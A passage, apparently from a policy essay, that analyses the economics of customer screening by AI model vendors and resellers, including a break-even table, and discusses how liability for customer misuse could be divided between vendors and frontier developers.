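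They also observe that cloud resellers typically know who their subscribers are but can't see what those subscribers do. A reseller that wanted the exemption would need its supplier to monitor the traffic. So a rule that put the whole duty on resellers would require them to stop activity they can't detect.

### When screening pays for the vendor

Contracts and laws change a vendor's behaviour only if leaving customers unchecked costs it more than checking them. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, of whom one on average will do serious harm, and a $30 check on each customer catches 90% of the harmful ones. Checking everyone costs $30,000 and catches 0.9 harmful customers on average. The vendor therefore saves money by checking only if each harmful customer would cost it more than about $33,000 ($30,000 ÷ 0.9).

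That assumes someone always traces the harm back to the vendor. In general, if screening costs C and is expected to remove r bad customers, and investigators trace a fraction p of bad customers back to the vendor, screening saves the vendor money when its loss per traced case is greater than C ÷ (r × p).

| Situation | Loss per traced case at which screening pays |
|---|---|
| Investigators trace every bad customer | About $33,000 |
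| They trace one in two | About $67,000 |
| They trace one in ten | About $333,000 |
| They trace one in ten, and the check drives away 20 good customers worth $500 each | About $444,000 |
| They trace one in ten, and the vendor checks only the 100 riskiest customers, who account for 80% of the risk | About $42,000 |

For society as a whole, screening is well worth the cost. If each bad customer causes $4 million in losses, spending $30,000 on checks prevents 90% of that, an expected $3.6 million. But a vendor with only $250,000 in assets would lose money by screening. If investigators trace one case in ten, the checks save the vendor at most 0.9 × 0.1 × $250,000, or $22,500. To break even, it would need to have about $333,000 to lose. Raising its liability from $1 million to $10 million would make no difference, because it can't pay more than $250,000 either way.

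The threat of suspension can give a vendor reason to screen customers even when liability doesn't, because the vendor could lose future income as well as present assets. If losing the model would destroy a business whose future profits are worth $2 million, screening saves the vendor an expected $180,000. If one case in two is traced instead of one in ten, screening becomes worthwhile for a potential loss one-fifth as large. A developer that requires user codes and good logs therefore also gives vendors a stronger reason to check their customers.

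The cheapest improvement in the table is to check only the customers who can write their own prompts or test live systems. A vendor usually knows who they are and could spend far more than $30 on each. This works only if the vendor correctly judges which customers are risky, since an attacker who learns which customers skip the check will try to look like one of them.

### Where to put the duty

There are good practical reasons to make the developer responsible. Only a few companies train frontier models, they can afford lawyers and detection systems, and they can compare traffic from many vendors. Wang describes a related position he calls "frontier-provider sovereignty". In this view, the company that makes the most capable models should have special authority over their use because it sees their dangers first.

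Wang's main objection is that the developer would have "authority without consequence". The developer knows the model but not the customer's contract, the local rules or who approved a particular action. If it had to answer for every customer, it might also demand each vendor's customer list or stop approving small vendors, as banks dropped money transfer firms. But it can prevent harm without knowing every customer, by approving narrower products, requiring logs and acting on patterns that no single vendor could see.

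Wang would leave the final decision about each important action to the organisation that authorises it and bears the consequences, while developers keep control over what the models can do. This works well for a bank that uses AI in its own business, but less well for a vendor whose customer attacks a hospital, because the hospital bears most of the consequences and had no say in the decision.

The vendor is still the best placed to check the customer, and it earns money from the sale, but it may be too small to pay for the harm and may know too little to prevent it. Reed and colleagues object to placing the whole burden on any one company in the chain, because that company would be liable for things it neither knew about nor controlled. A fairer rule would require the vendor to run specific, affordable checks and carry some insurance, and would require the developer to pass on warnings about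 suspicious users. A vendor that met these requirements would have a defence if a clever impostor got through.

If the vendor and the developer both have duties, each may assume that the other is doing the work. Lingo Telecom made much the same assumption when it relied on a tick-box form from its customer. Dividing the tasks in advance reduces this danger. The vendor would identify customers, verify that they have authorised each test and keep the records. The developer would limit what the product can do, watch for patterns and inspect a sample of the vendor's checks. Each would answer for its own tasks. Reed and colleagues similarly suggest allocating responsibility by each company's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

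Dividing the tasks doesn't settle who pays when the vendor can't. If the hospital has lost $4 million and the vendor has $1 million in insurance, $3 million of the loss is still unpaid. Banking standards leave a bank responsible when it relies on another firm's customer check. A similar rule would make the developer pay the rest for any product it had approved. The developer would then have a strong reason to ask about insurance and customer checks before approving a product, but also a reason to reject more vendors, including careful ones that can't afford much insurance.

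A compromise would make the developer cover the shortfall only if it had neglected its own tasks, for example by ignoring repeated warnings or never asking how the vendor screens customers. This would better protect small vendors' access. But if the vendor and developer had both been careful and the impostor still got through, the hospital or its insurer would bear the whole loss.
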